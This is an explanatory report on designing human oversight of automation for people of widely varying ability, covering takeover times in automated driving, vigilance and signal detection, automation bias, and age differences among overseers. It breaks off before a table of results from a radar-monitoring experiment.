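# Designing human oversight of automation for people of widely varying ability

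## What overseers are asked to do, and why their differences matter

Human oversight of automation means giving a person the job of catching a machine's mistakes. Pilots watch autopilots, drivers watch self-steering cars, and doctors read scans that software has already read. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will make such oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems.

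An *overseer* is anyone expected to watch an automated system, take over from it, or check and correct what it does. This definition is broader than that of Gaube and colleagues, who hold that oversight requires explicit assignment and training. A hospital can choose and train the people who review its software, whereas a carmaker's overseers are whichever licensed drivers buy its cars.

### Watching, standing by and checking

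Continuous watching is the oversight job most people will meet, because driver assistance requires it. At Level 2 on the driving automation scale of SAE, the engineers' society, the car steers and controls its speed while the human remains the driver. SAE (2022) tells drivers, "You must constantly supervise these support features." In *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, DeMattia describes a Mercedes system that can drive through a city from start to destination, but the driver has to pay attention throughout, keep hands on the wheel and take over when necessary. Level 2 is now ordinary equipment. As of July 2026, 70.5 per cent of new passenger vehicles in China had it, according to the ministry figures in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The job depends above all on sustained attention, the ability to keep looking for something that hardly ever happens.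 Speed matters too, because the car may give no warning. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* notes that any need to intervene must allow for the time a human takes to perceive and react.

Overseers have a different job in *conditional automation*, Level 3 in driving, where they stand by. The system does the whole task for a time, and the person may look away but must take over when asked. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drove on motorways at up to 60 km/h while the driver read emails. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) reported that BMW was dropping the system as too costly for the few situations it could handle, and that Mercedes had paused its own. Other carmakers are continuing. *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports that GM's eyes-off system will start on a 2028 Cadillac. *BYD secures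 permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (TechNode, 2026) describes trials at twice the speed of BMW's system, at which a car travels twice as far in the time a driver takes to look up from an email.

A *takeover request* is the signal that calls the driver back. To answer it, the driver has to drop one task, look at the road, understand it and act, all quickly. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may carry out a *minimum risk manoeuvre* by itself, such as slowing to a stop. In rare cases, such as a mechanical failure, the driver must take over without a request, according to Autos Innovate's *Level 3 Automated Driving*, an explainer from the car industry. *Levels of Automation*, from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, sounds as if a request will always come, because it says the driver "must be available to take over upon request".

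In offices and hospitals, oversight often means checking decisions one by one. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that reads a CT scan of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist looks at the same scan and accepts the finding or overrides it. A caseworker who reviews a computer's recommendation on a benefit claim is in much the same position. The result depends mainly on whether the reviewer knows enough to see when the output is wrong and forms a judgement that does not merely follow it. A few seconds seldom make a difference. The reviewer also needs the right information on the screen, the authority to override and the time to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn that without these, people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

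### One takeover, second by second

Differences between people are measured most visibly in conditionally automated driving. However, in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers use "takeover time", "reaction time" and "response time" inconsistently. Some researchers measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues measure until the driver's first conscious input, which experimenters usually detect as a steering movement of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10 per cent. They prefer this later endpoint because returning the hands to the wheel is largely a reflex and its timing varies little between scenarios.

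*Takeover time*, then, runs from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate control input. The *time budget* runs from the same request to the point where the system can no longer cope. The *takeover buffer* is what remains:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

A designer sets the buffer in advance by subtracting the predicted takeover time from the time available. After the event, subtracting the observed takeover time instead gives the margin the driver actually had.

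Suppose an automated car travelling at a steady 120 km/h, about 33 metres a second, alerts its driver to take over 7 seconds before it would reach a blockage in its lane, a warning time common in experiments. Both drivers below need 3 seconds to change lane once they start steering. The figures are illustrative.

| Moment | Quicker driver | Slower driver |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request | 0 s, 233 m to the obstacle | 0 s, 233 m to the obstacle |
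| First deliberate input | 2.9 s, 137 m left | 5.5 s, 50 m left |
| End of manoeuvre | 5.9 s | 8.5 s |
| End of time budget | 7.0 s | 7.0 s |
| Takeover buffer | 4.1 s | 1.5 s |

The slower driver responded within the budget, so a test that recorded only whether people responded in time would pass both drivers. But the slower driver's response left a buffer of only 1.5 seconds, and the lane change needed 3. A handover is safe only if the takeover time plus the time for the manoeuvre stays within the budget. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, so designers cannot simply make the budget very long.

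### Failing to see, and failing to look

People detect rare signals less reliably the longer they watch for them, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the study of this effect to Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which people watched a clock hand for occasional irregular movements and missed more of them as time passed.

A fall in detections has more than one possible cause, which is the argument of *Beyond detection rate* against relying on that figure alone. Signal detection theory separates *sensitivity*, how well a person tells signals from non-signals, from *response bias*, how ready the person is to report one. Sensitivity, written d′, comes from the hit rate H (the share of real signals the person reports) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of non-signals the person reports):

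d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Take two reviewers who each catch 70 per cent of a system's errors. One also flags 5 per cent of its correct outputs, the other 40 per cent. Their detection rates are identical, yet d′ is about 2.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second, who is mostly catching errors by objecting a lot. Telling the second reviewer to be more cautious would cut the false alarms and the catches together. Klein and Feltmate add a complication: a person who has looked away or started daydreaming reports nothing at all for a while, and in the data that is hard to distinguish from a change in sensitivity and bias.

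Overseers can also trust an automated system too much. *Complacency* means checking the system less than its risk of failure warrants, usually because it has been reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, links it to conditions in which other tasks compete for the operator's attention, so it need not be laziness. *Automation bias* means following an automated recommendation instead of searching and judging for oneself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people both to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, uses a strict measure of automation bias from earlier work, counting cases in which a person first judged correctly, then saw a wrong output and switched to it.

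Everyday records show little about how well overseers catch errors, because a reliable system seldom makes any. One way to measure this is to place known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among real cases and check whether overseers catch them.

### Why the average misleads

The average takeover time is the wrong number to design to, though designers like averages because a single number is easy to work with. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically skewed to the right, with most people bunched at the quick end and a minority taking far longer. That minority is the *tail*, the slowest or least accurate part of a population.

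If nine drivers each take 2.5 seconds to respond effectively and a tenth takes 9, the mean is 3.15 seconds. A budget of 7 seconds then looks more than generous, but the tenth driver still reaches the obstacle before responding effectively. The mean can even improve while the arrangement gets more dangerous. If a new alert saves each of the nine quick drivers half a second but confuses the slow one for two more seconds, the mean drops to 2.9 seconds.

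A review team's average can hide one weak reviewer. Suppose ten reviewers have equal caseloads, and nine of them catch 95 per cent of a system's errors while the tenth catches 35 per cent. The team's average is still 89 per cent, but the tenth reviewer lets through more errors than the other nine combined. The high average does little to protect people whose cases go to that reviewer.

### Differences between people, within one person and between situations

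A driver may respond late because they are generally slow, because they are usually quick but slept badly, or because the road is so busy that anyone would hesitate. Liang and colleagues found 23 influences on takeover time and sorted them into the demands of the task, such as traffic, road and weather, and the capability of the driver. Capability includes both lasting traits and passing states such as fatigue and drowsiness.

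Passing states can change a person's performance substantially. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* (Vaughan and Birney, 2023) reports that reaction time varies roughly as much within a person as between people, and that on more complex mental tasks the variation within a person is typically about half as large as the variation between people. In one study it cites, the same person's scores differed between sessions by as much, on average, as the scores of people 8.8 years apart in age. *Parameterizing Practice in a Longitudinal Measurement Burst Design to Dissociate Retest Effects* reports a larger share for stable differences. Of the variation in how inconsistent people's response times were, 68 per cent lay between people, 26 per cent within a person across weeks and 6 per cent within a person across years. But the participants were older adults, more than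 half of them with some cognitive impairment, and such a mixed group will show large differences between its members. The day-to-day share would probably be larger in a screened and trained workforce.

Lasting differences between overseers and temporary changes in one person's ability need different remedies. A longer time budget, better selection or training can deal with a lasting difference, but none of them shows when a normally excellent overseer has slept only four hours. That requires rest rules, rotation or some check of the person's current state, because a single qualifying test taken when the person was rested will miss the problem.

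Age is a tempting but rough proxy for ability. According to WHO's *Ageing and health* (2025), the changes of ageing are only loosely associated with age in years, and some 80-year-olds have capacities similar to those of many 30-year-olds. The direction of change also depends on the ability. In *Heterogeneous Indicators of Cognitive Performance and Performance Variability Across the Lifespan*, Rutter, Vahia and colleagues (2020) studied 10,060 people who took online tests. Responses on a choice task slowed by about 5 milliseconds a year after the age of 17, while accuracy rose slightly. Over forty years, that slowing adds up to roughly 200 milliseconds, about one standard deviation of the differences between participants, so many older people were faster than many younger ones. The participants were volunteers on a website and the analysis stopped at 70, so the findings are of little use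 for the oldest drivers. Designers also cannot safely assume that older groups are always more varied. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* found that, on some common cognitive measures, the spread between people was stable across adult life.

Age remains useful for making sure that a test sample includes people likely to be slow, but it is a poor guide to what a particular person can do.

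### The order of the design steps

The designer first measures whichever ability the job draws on, among the people who will actually do it, on their bad days as well as their good ones. The designer then decides how far into the tail of that distribution the arrangement must reach and what will protect the people beyond it. Warnings, the time budget and the fallback come next, because the time budget depends on the slowest person it has to cover.

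Adapting the handover to the individual and the moment comes after setting up the fallback, because any estimate of a person's state will sometimes be wrong and the fallback has to catch the error. An organisation that can pick its overseers then chooses and trains them, and perhaps pairs them. The last step is to test the whole arrangement, with the least able of the intended overseers doing the job under the conditions they will face in use.

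## Measuring how quickly different people can take over

Nearly everything researchers know about taking over from an automated car comes from driving simulators. A volunteer sits in a mock-up car that drives itself, usually does some other task, and then gets a takeover request, often because something is blocking the lane ahead. The experimenters record how soon the driver acts and how well they handle the car afterwards. Most comparisons between groups are by age. In some, older drivers were slower, and in others there was no difference. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how absorbed the drivers were in their other task and how much time they had to take over.

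### Speed and quality

Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate input. *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving* (Li, Blythe and colleagues, 2019) also reports two other measures. "Reaction time" ends earlier, when the driver's eyes are on the road, hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals. "Indicator time" ends later, when the driver signals a lane change, which gives a rough idea of when the driver decided what to do.

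None of these times shows whether the driver then drove well. One measure of that is time to collision, the number of seconds the car would need to reach the obstacle at its current speed. Li and colleagues took it at the moment the car had moved far enough sideways to miss the obstacle:

time to collision = distance left to the obstacle ÷ speed at that moment

A driver who gets clear 50 metres short of a stopped car, at 25 metres a second, has 2 seconds in hand. Li and colleagues count anything under 1.5 seconds as a critical encounter. They also calculated a resulting acceleration, which combines the hardest braking or speeding up with the hardest sideways movement:

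resulting acceleration = √(maximum lengthwise acceleration² + maximum sideways acceleration²)

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) assesses subjective quality as well as reaction times and objective quality, on the view that a takeover should be both comfortable and safe. The objective measures include collisions, variation in steering wheel angle, and the combined acceleration from braking and swerving. For example, braking at 3 m/s² while swerving at 4 m/s² gives a combined acceleration of 5 m/s². A higher figure means a rougher takeover.

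Drivers who take over quickly don't always drive well afterwards. Li and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Gold and others in which drivers given 7 seconds' warning braked after 3.10 seconds on average, while those given 5 seconds' warning braked after 2.06 seconds but drove worse. Comparing takeover times alone would wrongly favour the shorter warning. In a 2016 experiment by Zeeb and others, writing an email, reading the news or watching a video hardly changed takeover time but made the driving afterwards worse, an effect that takeover time alone would not have revealed.

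In Li and colleagues' data, how quickly drivers took over was only weakly related to how well they did it. Among drivers who had been reading, the slower ones tended to have shorter times to collision and less steady steering, but the correlations were about 0.25, so takeover time accounted for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in either measure. Among drivers who had been watching the road, there was no significant correlation.

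A slow takeover does not always mean the driver is incapable. TRL's *Other activities during conditional automation* (2021), a literature review, found evidence that drivers use all the time available, sometimes to finish what they were doing. It also found that drivers may drift across lane boundaries in the first few seconds after taking over, which a measurement that ends at the driver's first input will miss.

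### Short warnings and little sign of an age gap

Körber, Gold and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of age on the take-over of vehicle control*, gave younger and older drivers a time budget of 7 seconds. Some takeovers came while the driver was answering questions over a hands-free phone. These are the mean takeover times in seconds, as Liang and colleagues reproduce them:

| Traffic | Younger, no task | Older, no task | Younger, on phone | Older, on phone |
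|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.58 | 2.41 | 2.76 | 2.62 |
| Medium | 3.32 | 3.41 | 3.70 | 3.25 |
| Heavy | 3.52 | 3.41 | 3.66 | 3.56 |

The older drivers were quicker on average in five of the six comparisons, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Traffic mattered much more than age. Both groups took about a second longer in heavy traffic than in light traffic.

The older drivers did drive differently, braking more often and harder and keeping a longer time to collision. Such braking is cautious when nothing is behind but dangerous when a lorry is following closely. It will still count as good driving in both cases if it is judged only by time to collision with the obstacle ahead.

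Clark and Feng (2017), in *Age differences in the takeover of vehicle control*, compared 17 drivers aged 18 to 35 with 18 older drivers, using takeover warnings of 4.5 and 7.5 seconds. The drivers chose what to do while the car drove itself. Li and colleagues report that 4.5 seconds was generally enough for both groups. Feng told Insurance Journal (2016) that both groups could take over safely and in time, although the older drivers tended to brake harder.

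Letting drivers choose what to do makes this experiment more lifelike but harder to interpret, because the two groups chose differently. Younger drivers preferred electronic devices, while older drivers preferred to talk, which they could do while watching the road. Li and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that older drivers got more heavily involved in other tasks than younger ones, but Feng's own summary in Insurance Journal was that older drivers did more than the researchers expected, though still less than the younger group.

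### A longer warning and a tablet to read

Li and colleagues tested 76 drivers, 37 aged 20 to 35 and 39 aged 60 to 81. The car drove itself for one minute, then prompted the driver to take over because a stationary car was blocking the lane 20 seconds ahead. The road was straight and otherwise empty. Each driver did this once while watching the road and once while reading aloud from a tablet set 45 degrees to the left, so the driver's face was turned away from the road. Reading aloud let the experimenters check that the driver was reading.

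| Mean, in seconds | Younger, watching | Older, watching | Younger, reading | Older, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 1.30 | 1.37 | 2.12 | 2.92 |
| Takeover time | 2.60 | 2.35 | 3.10 | 4.47 |
| Indicator time | 6.58 | 6.56 | 7.41 | 10.09 |
| Time to collision | 10.53 | 11.96 | 10.14 | 8.68 |

Among drivers who had been watching the road, the older group was slightly quicker to take over. Reading added half a second to the younger drivers' takeover time and more than two seconds to the older drivers'.

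The table also shows that the gap between older and younger readers grew at each stage. Older readers were 0.8 seconds behind in getting their eyes, hands and feet back into place, 1.4 seconds behind at the first input and 2.7 seconds behind at the indicator. Stiff joints or slow hands might explain the first gap, but they don't explain well why it keeps growing after the driver is already steering or braking. That growth looks more like the result of slower understanding of the road or slower decisions.

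Nobody crashed. The only critical encounter, at 1.38 seconds, involved an older driver who had been reading on the city road. But the older drivers handled the car more roughly than the younger ones. Their steering wheel angle varied by 8.5 degrees, compared with 5.2, and their resulting acceleration was 2.95 m/s², compared with 2.26. Unlike the gap in speed, these differences did not depend significantly on whether the driver had been reading.

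An experiment in Tsukuba, Japan, found the same pattern under much more pressure. It compared 35 drivers aged over 65 with 35 aged under 35. They had 4 seconds to take over, and were tested with and without a listening task. The older drivers steered less steadily than the younger ones, by about the same amount with or without the task. Giving older drivers more time may therefore fix their lateness without making their steering steadier.

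### The wider evidence on age

Most of these experiments are short. In *Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024), 42 older drivers (mean age 65) and 40 younger ones (mean age 37) faced hazards after 7.5 and 38.5 minutes of partly automated (Level 2) driving. The older drivers took longer to take over, braked or swerved harder and wandered more in their lane, even though they were less drowsy and spent less time looking at optional tasks. When older drivers did take up such tasks, they crashed more.

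That result, from a comparison with people in early middle age rather than students, clearly counts against older drivers, but it is not typical. Reviewers collected 14 simulator studies of takeover by older drivers, and five found poorer takeover performance in the older group. The reviewers concluded that most of the studies found older drivers slower overall, but that results on takeover quality were mixed. Simple counts like this can mislead, because a study may be too small to detect a difference and still be counted as finding none.

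A meta-analysis, which pools results numerically, partly addresses that problem. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, gathered 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They compared pairs of conditions within the same study, correlated conditions with takeover times across studies, then combined the two approaches in one statistical model. They found no consistent effect of age. Across studies, participants' mean age correlated only weakly with mean takeover time, at 0.22. This correlation is hard to attribute to age because studies with older participants also tended to use less urgent scenarios, in which drivers of any age take over more slowly.

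Several other conditions did have clear effects. These are average changes in mean takeover time from comparisons within the same study:

| Change in conditions | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
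| Takeover request given, instead of none | −0.58 s |

Holding a phone or tablet therefore delays the average driver about as much as age delayed the readers in Li and colleagues' experiment. This is more useful to a carmaker than knowing the driver's age, because the carmaker can fix a screen to the dashboard so that drivers don't have to hold one.

### Why the experiments disagree

Li and colleagues attribute their result largely to the long warning. They argue that it made the task easier, and that older people tend to be slower but just as accurate on easy tasks, while on hard ones they keep pace but make more mistakes. This fits Körber and colleagues' finding of no age gap in takeover time at 7 seconds. But the long warning can't be the whole explanation, because the drivers who were watching the road had the same 20 seconds and showed no age gap of that kind. Clark and Feng's older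 drivers also responded faster on the longer of their two warnings, which is the opposite of what we would expect from this argument.

What a driver is doing before taking over seems to matter at least as much as the driver's age. A hands-free phone call lets drivers keep their eyes on the road, and in Körber and colleagues' experiment it changed mean takeover times by less than 0.4 seconds in either age group. Reading aloud with the head turned away distracts the driver much more.

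But the task does not fully explain the age gap either. Li and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Miller and others in which drivers read a story on a handheld tablet and had a shorter warning. Age made no significant difference. They attribute this to the drivers being free to stop reading and look up whenever they liked. That may be right, but the gap may also appear only when an absorbing task is combined with a long warning, so that older drivers have both more to recover from and the time to recover carefully. To test this, researchers could give both age groups the same compulsory reading task with a 7-second and a 20-second warning.

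Studies probably underestimate the effect of age because of how researchers recruit volunteers. Li and colleagues recruited many of their older drivers through an existing user group for older drivers, and required everyone to be driving already. Their older drivers also had more recent practice than the younger ones. Only 16 of the 39 older drivers drove less than 6,000 miles a year, compared with 28 of the 37 younger drivers. People who have stopped driving on motorways, or who feel ill in simulators, seldom appear in the data. The data therefore poorly represent the people a designer should worry about most, though they describe healthy, confident older drivers fairly well.

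Small samples can also hide real differences. With 17 drivers in one group and 18 in the other, as in Clark and Feng's experiment, the true difference must be nearly one standard deviation for a simple comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Takeover times in Körber and colleagues' experiment had standard deviations of roughly 0.9 to 1.4 seconds. An experiment the size of Clark and Feng's would therefore usually miss a real half-second difference between age groups.

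The best-supported conclusion is that healthy older drivers who are looking at the road can take over about as quickly as younger ones, but that a deep interruption can slow them much more, and that they tend to brake or steer harder after taking over.

### What may lie behind age

If age is a rough proxy for certain abilities, the next step is to measure those abilities directly. The Tsukuba researchers tested executive function, the mental processes that control and direct other thinking. Their tests measured how well people updated what they held in memory, held back an automatic response, and shifted between tasks. The researchers then compared the scores with how people steered after taking over.

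Drivers who were better at shifting between tasks steered more steadily after a takeover if a listening task had occupied them beforehand, and those who updated their memory more accurately steered more steadily if there had been no such task. Both links make sense, since a driver taking over has to drop one job and take in a new scene. But they were weak, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.26, and no test score predicted time to collision. The correlations also combine young and old drivers. The older group did worse on the tests and steered less steadily, so some of the apparent effect of executive function may be due to age.

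A better design compares older people with one another. In *The Impact of Working Memory Capacity on Takeover Performance Among Older Drivers*, Yan, Wang and He (2026) split 12 older drivers by their score on a test of working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, and compared both groups with 12 younger drivers. The car made no takeover requests, so drivers had to notice for themselves when the automation could not handle the situation. Older drivers with good working memory did about as well as the younger drivers on most measures. During a spoken memory task, lane position varied by about 10 centimetres among older drivers with poor working memory, compared with 5 among the other older drivers and 3.5 among the younger drivers.

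The drivers with poor working memory took back control soonest, after 80 seconds on average, while the other two groups left the automation on for well over 140 seconds. A test that scored only takeover speed would therefore have ranked the drivers with poor working memory first. After taking over, these drivers also drove more slowly and kept longer gaps. Yan and colleagues see this as caution by people who sense their own limits.

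The result is attractive but rests on very few people, as the published mean ages imply that the group with poor working memory had only four members. The lane-keeping figures may also be misleading. During the memory task, the younger drivers' speed varied by just 0.04 metres a second, which suggests they were using cruise control. The drivers with poor working memory had switched the automation off sooner, so the comparison may partly be between human and automated steering. The study justifies running a larger one, but it is too early to screen anybody on the basis of these findings.

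There is even less evidence on drivers with cognitive impairment. In *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Hajian, Abedi and colleagues (2025) tested 18 cognitively healthy people over 65 and five with mild cognitive impairment or very mild dementia on takeovers in a Toronto simulator. They used software to estimate emotion from the drivers' faces, but did not report how fast or how well anyone took over. In three of four road conditions, the impaired drivers' faces showed less emotional intensity during the request. The researchers suggest that these drivers may not have grasped how demanding the situation was.

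That would be a serious safety problem if it were true, but facial expressions are not enough to establish it. Dementia itself can dampen facial expression, and Hajian and colleagues point out that developers often train such software on younger, healthy faces. The statistics are also weaker than they look. With five people, the test they used on changes within each group cannot give a p-value (the chance of a change at least this large if there were no real effect) below about 0.06, yet they report values below 0.001, so they must have counted moments of video instead of people. Designers still have almost no measurements of how long a driver with early dementia needs to take over, even though these drivers may hold a valid licence.

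Experience helps with control more clearly than with speed. In an experiment led from Xiamen, China, Dai, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 26 novice drivers with 25 experienced ones in a moving simulator (*Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover*). The experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and swerved less hard. This affects the age comparisons, because older drivers usually have decades more practice, which may partly make up for abilities lost with age. Any test of who is likely to handle a takeover badly should also include young novices.

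Dai and colleagues found that denser traffic shortened takeover times, which contradicts Körber and colleagues. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, also associates higher traffic volumes with shorter times. The findings may conflict because traffic makes the situation feel more urgent, which speeds people up, but also blocks the escape route, which makes them stop and think. Dai and colleagues suggest that differences in driving culture could explain the conflict. Whatever the reason, takeover times measured in one country's traffic are an unreliable basis for a design sold in another.

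### The spread within every group

Mean takeover times in Zhang and colleagues' collection range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The extremes come from very different tasks, so they don't measure human ability in general. In one experiment, drivers who had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds, presumably because they saw no reason to hurry.

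The distribution of these means is skewed to the right, and individual drivers vary around each mean. Martens and Zhang (2020), who co-wrote the meta-analysis, warn in their slides on it, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the means suggest, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* reports a mean takeover time of 3.98 seconds in its Level 3 experiment. Women and men did not differ significantly on average, at 3.82 and 4.10 seconds, but the slowest woman took 9.45 seconds and the slowest man 16.3.

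Takeover times vary more in conditions where drivers take longer on average. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and standard deviation of takeover times across conditions. A change that adds a second to the average will therefore usually add more than a second for the slowest drivers.

In Li and colleagues' study, the older drivers took an average of 3.38 seconds across watching and reading, and the younger drivers took 2.84. The standard deviation was 1.71 seconds for the older drivers and 0.86 for the younger. Part of the older group's extra spread comes from mixing watching with reading, since reading slowed them so much, but they also varied more than the younger drivers on every measure when everyone was reading. Two standard deviations above the mean is 6.8 seconds for the older group and 4.6 for the younger, so a gap of about half a second at the average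 becomes more than two seconds near the slow end. These figures are only a rough guide because the data are skewed, and designing for the slowest drivers requires percentiles from the full distribution.

### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis used a real car. In the most direct comparison with the road, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. This is less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis.

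The two averages come from different people doing different jobs, so the difference between them is little evidence of how simulators affect takeover times, and it doesn't show that ordinary drivers are twice as fast on the road. A manufacturer's test driver is paid to watch the car and expects to intervene, unlike a customer answering email. The manufacturers may also have started and stopped timing at different points than the laboratories did.

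There are better reasons to think that simulators make drivers look better at taking over than they are. Volunteers know that a takeover is coming, and experimenters often let them practise first. In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers were a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. On the road, the first takeover may come months after the driver bought the car, without any practice. The automated drive before the takeover is also usually brief in experiments. Li and colleagues used one minute, partly to avoid simulator sickness, and they list longer automated drives, heavy traffic and sleeping drivers among the things still to test. However, some volunteers may respond more casually than they would to a real obstacle because a simulated crash can't hurt anyone. The published averages don't show which of these errors is larger.

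Real cars may also give drivers far less time to take over than laboratory experiments do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in which two cars were driven to the limits of their steering systems, and gives the time between the takeover request and each car leaving its lane. The averages were 0.56 seconds for one car and 0.47 for the other. Even the shortest mean takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection is longer than either. In those situations the driver's age would hardly matter, because almost anyone who waited for the request would be out of the lane before taking over.

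## Measuring how well different people keep watch

When a car fails without alerting the driver to take over, a quick driver has an advantage only if they are already paying attention. The same is true of anyone who watches a screen or a stream of AI outputs for rare errors. Researchers have compared how well people of different ages keep watch since at least the early 1960s. Older people do worse than younger people on some tasks, and as well or better on others. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences between the tasks and in how researchers recruited and rewarded volunteers.

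### How a vigilance test works

In 1943 Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, and his clock test grew out of that work, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. An observer watched a pointer step round a blank clock face once a second and pressed a button whenever it made a double jump. The double jumps were rare and irregular, and the test lasted about two hours. People seldom miss a double jump at first, so later misses reflect lapses of attention more than poor eyesight. The vigilance decrement usually appears within 15 to 30 minutes, and sometimes within five, according to *Transcranial Doppler Sonography Reveals Reductions in Hemispheric Asymmetry in Healthy Older Adults* (Harwood, Greenwood and Shaw, 2017).

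Later tests work in much the same way. The experimenter plants a few signals in a long run of ordinary events, and so knows exactly what each person caught, missed and wrongly reported. The tests differ in what the person has to do. On Mackworth's clock, people respond only to the rare signal. In the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), they press a key for almost every digit and must hold back when a particular one, usually 3, appears. In the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, a counter on the screen starts at an unpredictable moment, and people press a key when they notice it. They don't have to tell it apart from other events.

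### Seeing less, or reporting less

Suppose two people watch the same display for an hour. In the first ten minutes, each reports 90 per cent of the signals and wrongly reports 10 per cent of the non-signals. In the last ten minutes, each reports only 75 per cent of the signals.

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both watchers, first ten minutes | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
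| Watcher A, last ten minutes | 75% | 3% | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Watcher B, last ten minutes | 75% | 25% | 1.3 | 0 |

Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), as before. A common measure of response bias uses the same two numbers:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A c of zero means the person favors neither reporting nor staying silent, and a positive c means the person needs stronger evidence before reporting anything. At the start, z(H) is 1.28 and z(F) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of zero.

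Watcher A can still tell signals from non-signals as well as before but has become reluctant to report. A reminder that misses matter more than false alarms might bring back the hits and some of the false alarms. Watcher B reports more non-signals than before and still catches fewer signals. B needs a clearer signal, a slower stream of events or a rest, rather than a reminder. Both patterns occur in practice. In one experiment with a continuously changing display, growing reluctance to report seemed to cause most of the fall in detections.

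Measuring one person this precisely takes many signals. Harwood and colleagues showed ten signals in each ten-minute period, so a single miss changed a person's hit rate by ten percentage points. More signals would give a more reliable hit rate but make the test less like a real watch, in which a signal may come once a week.

### Tests on which older people keep up

Harwood and colleagues cite a large study by Giambra and Quilter that found no effect of age on vigilance. More than 500 people aged 18 to 91 took a 62-minute version of Mackworth's clock test. In a smaller experiment, 62 healthy young, middle-aged and older people watched a rapid series of digits at six levels of visual degradation, for about eight minutes each. Their sensitivity fell over time, and fell further when the digits were harder to see, but the decline was the same in all three age groups.

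Robison, Diede and colleagues (2022), in *A multimodal analysis of sustained attention in younger and older adults*, gave the Psychomotor Vigilance Task to 60 younger and 62 older adults for about 30 minutes. The younger adults' responses slowed by about 15 milliseconds with each five-minute block, while the older adults' responses did not slow significantly. The researchers interrupted the test at 30 random moments to ask participants what they were thinking about, and the older adults reported less mind-wandering and fewer spells of blankness or drowsiness.

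The older adults were about 48 milliseconds slower on average, which could be due to chance, but the age gap was widest among the slowest responses. An overseer who never drifts off for long can still respond late when speed matters, so a designer needs to look at both the slowest responses and how performance changes over the watch.

Older people did better still in an experiment that imitated factory inspection. *Aging and vigilance* (2010) compared 18 younger adults (mean age 21) with 17 older adults (mean age 64). Participants spent 50 minutes pressing a key for each good part and holding back for the rare bad one. The younger adults wrongly passed 19 per cent of bad parts early on and 43 per cent later, while the older adults' figure stayed at about 17.5 per cent. In both groups, the people who responded fastest made the most errors.

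This advantage in holding back is fairly general. *Age differences in sustained attention tasks* (Vallesi, Tronelli and colleagues, 2021) pooled 12 studies of the SART and similar tasks, covering 832 younger and 690 older adults. The older adults were about one standard deviation slower but about 0.6 standard deviations better at holding back. Results varied so much between studies that another study could easily find the opposite. Many of the tests also lasted less than 15 minutes, so they measure how carefully people respond more than how long they can continue to do so.

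### Tests on which older people fall behind

Other researchers using Mackworth's clock found a clear age difference. *Age-Related Differences in Complex Monitoring Performance* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1981) describes a 1964 experiment by Surwillo and Quilter in which people aged 22 to 82 watched the clock for an hour. Those over 60 detected fewer signals, but only because their performance declined more towards the end. A 20-minute test might have shown no age difference.

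Thackray and Touchstone, who worked for the American aviation regulator, suspected that having to search made the difference. They tested 45 people, 15 in each of three age groups, on a simulated radar display. Sixteen aircraft were always on the screen, each with its own block of letters and numbers. Over two hours, 40 altitude readings changed to a value above or below set limits. These are the average errors per person:

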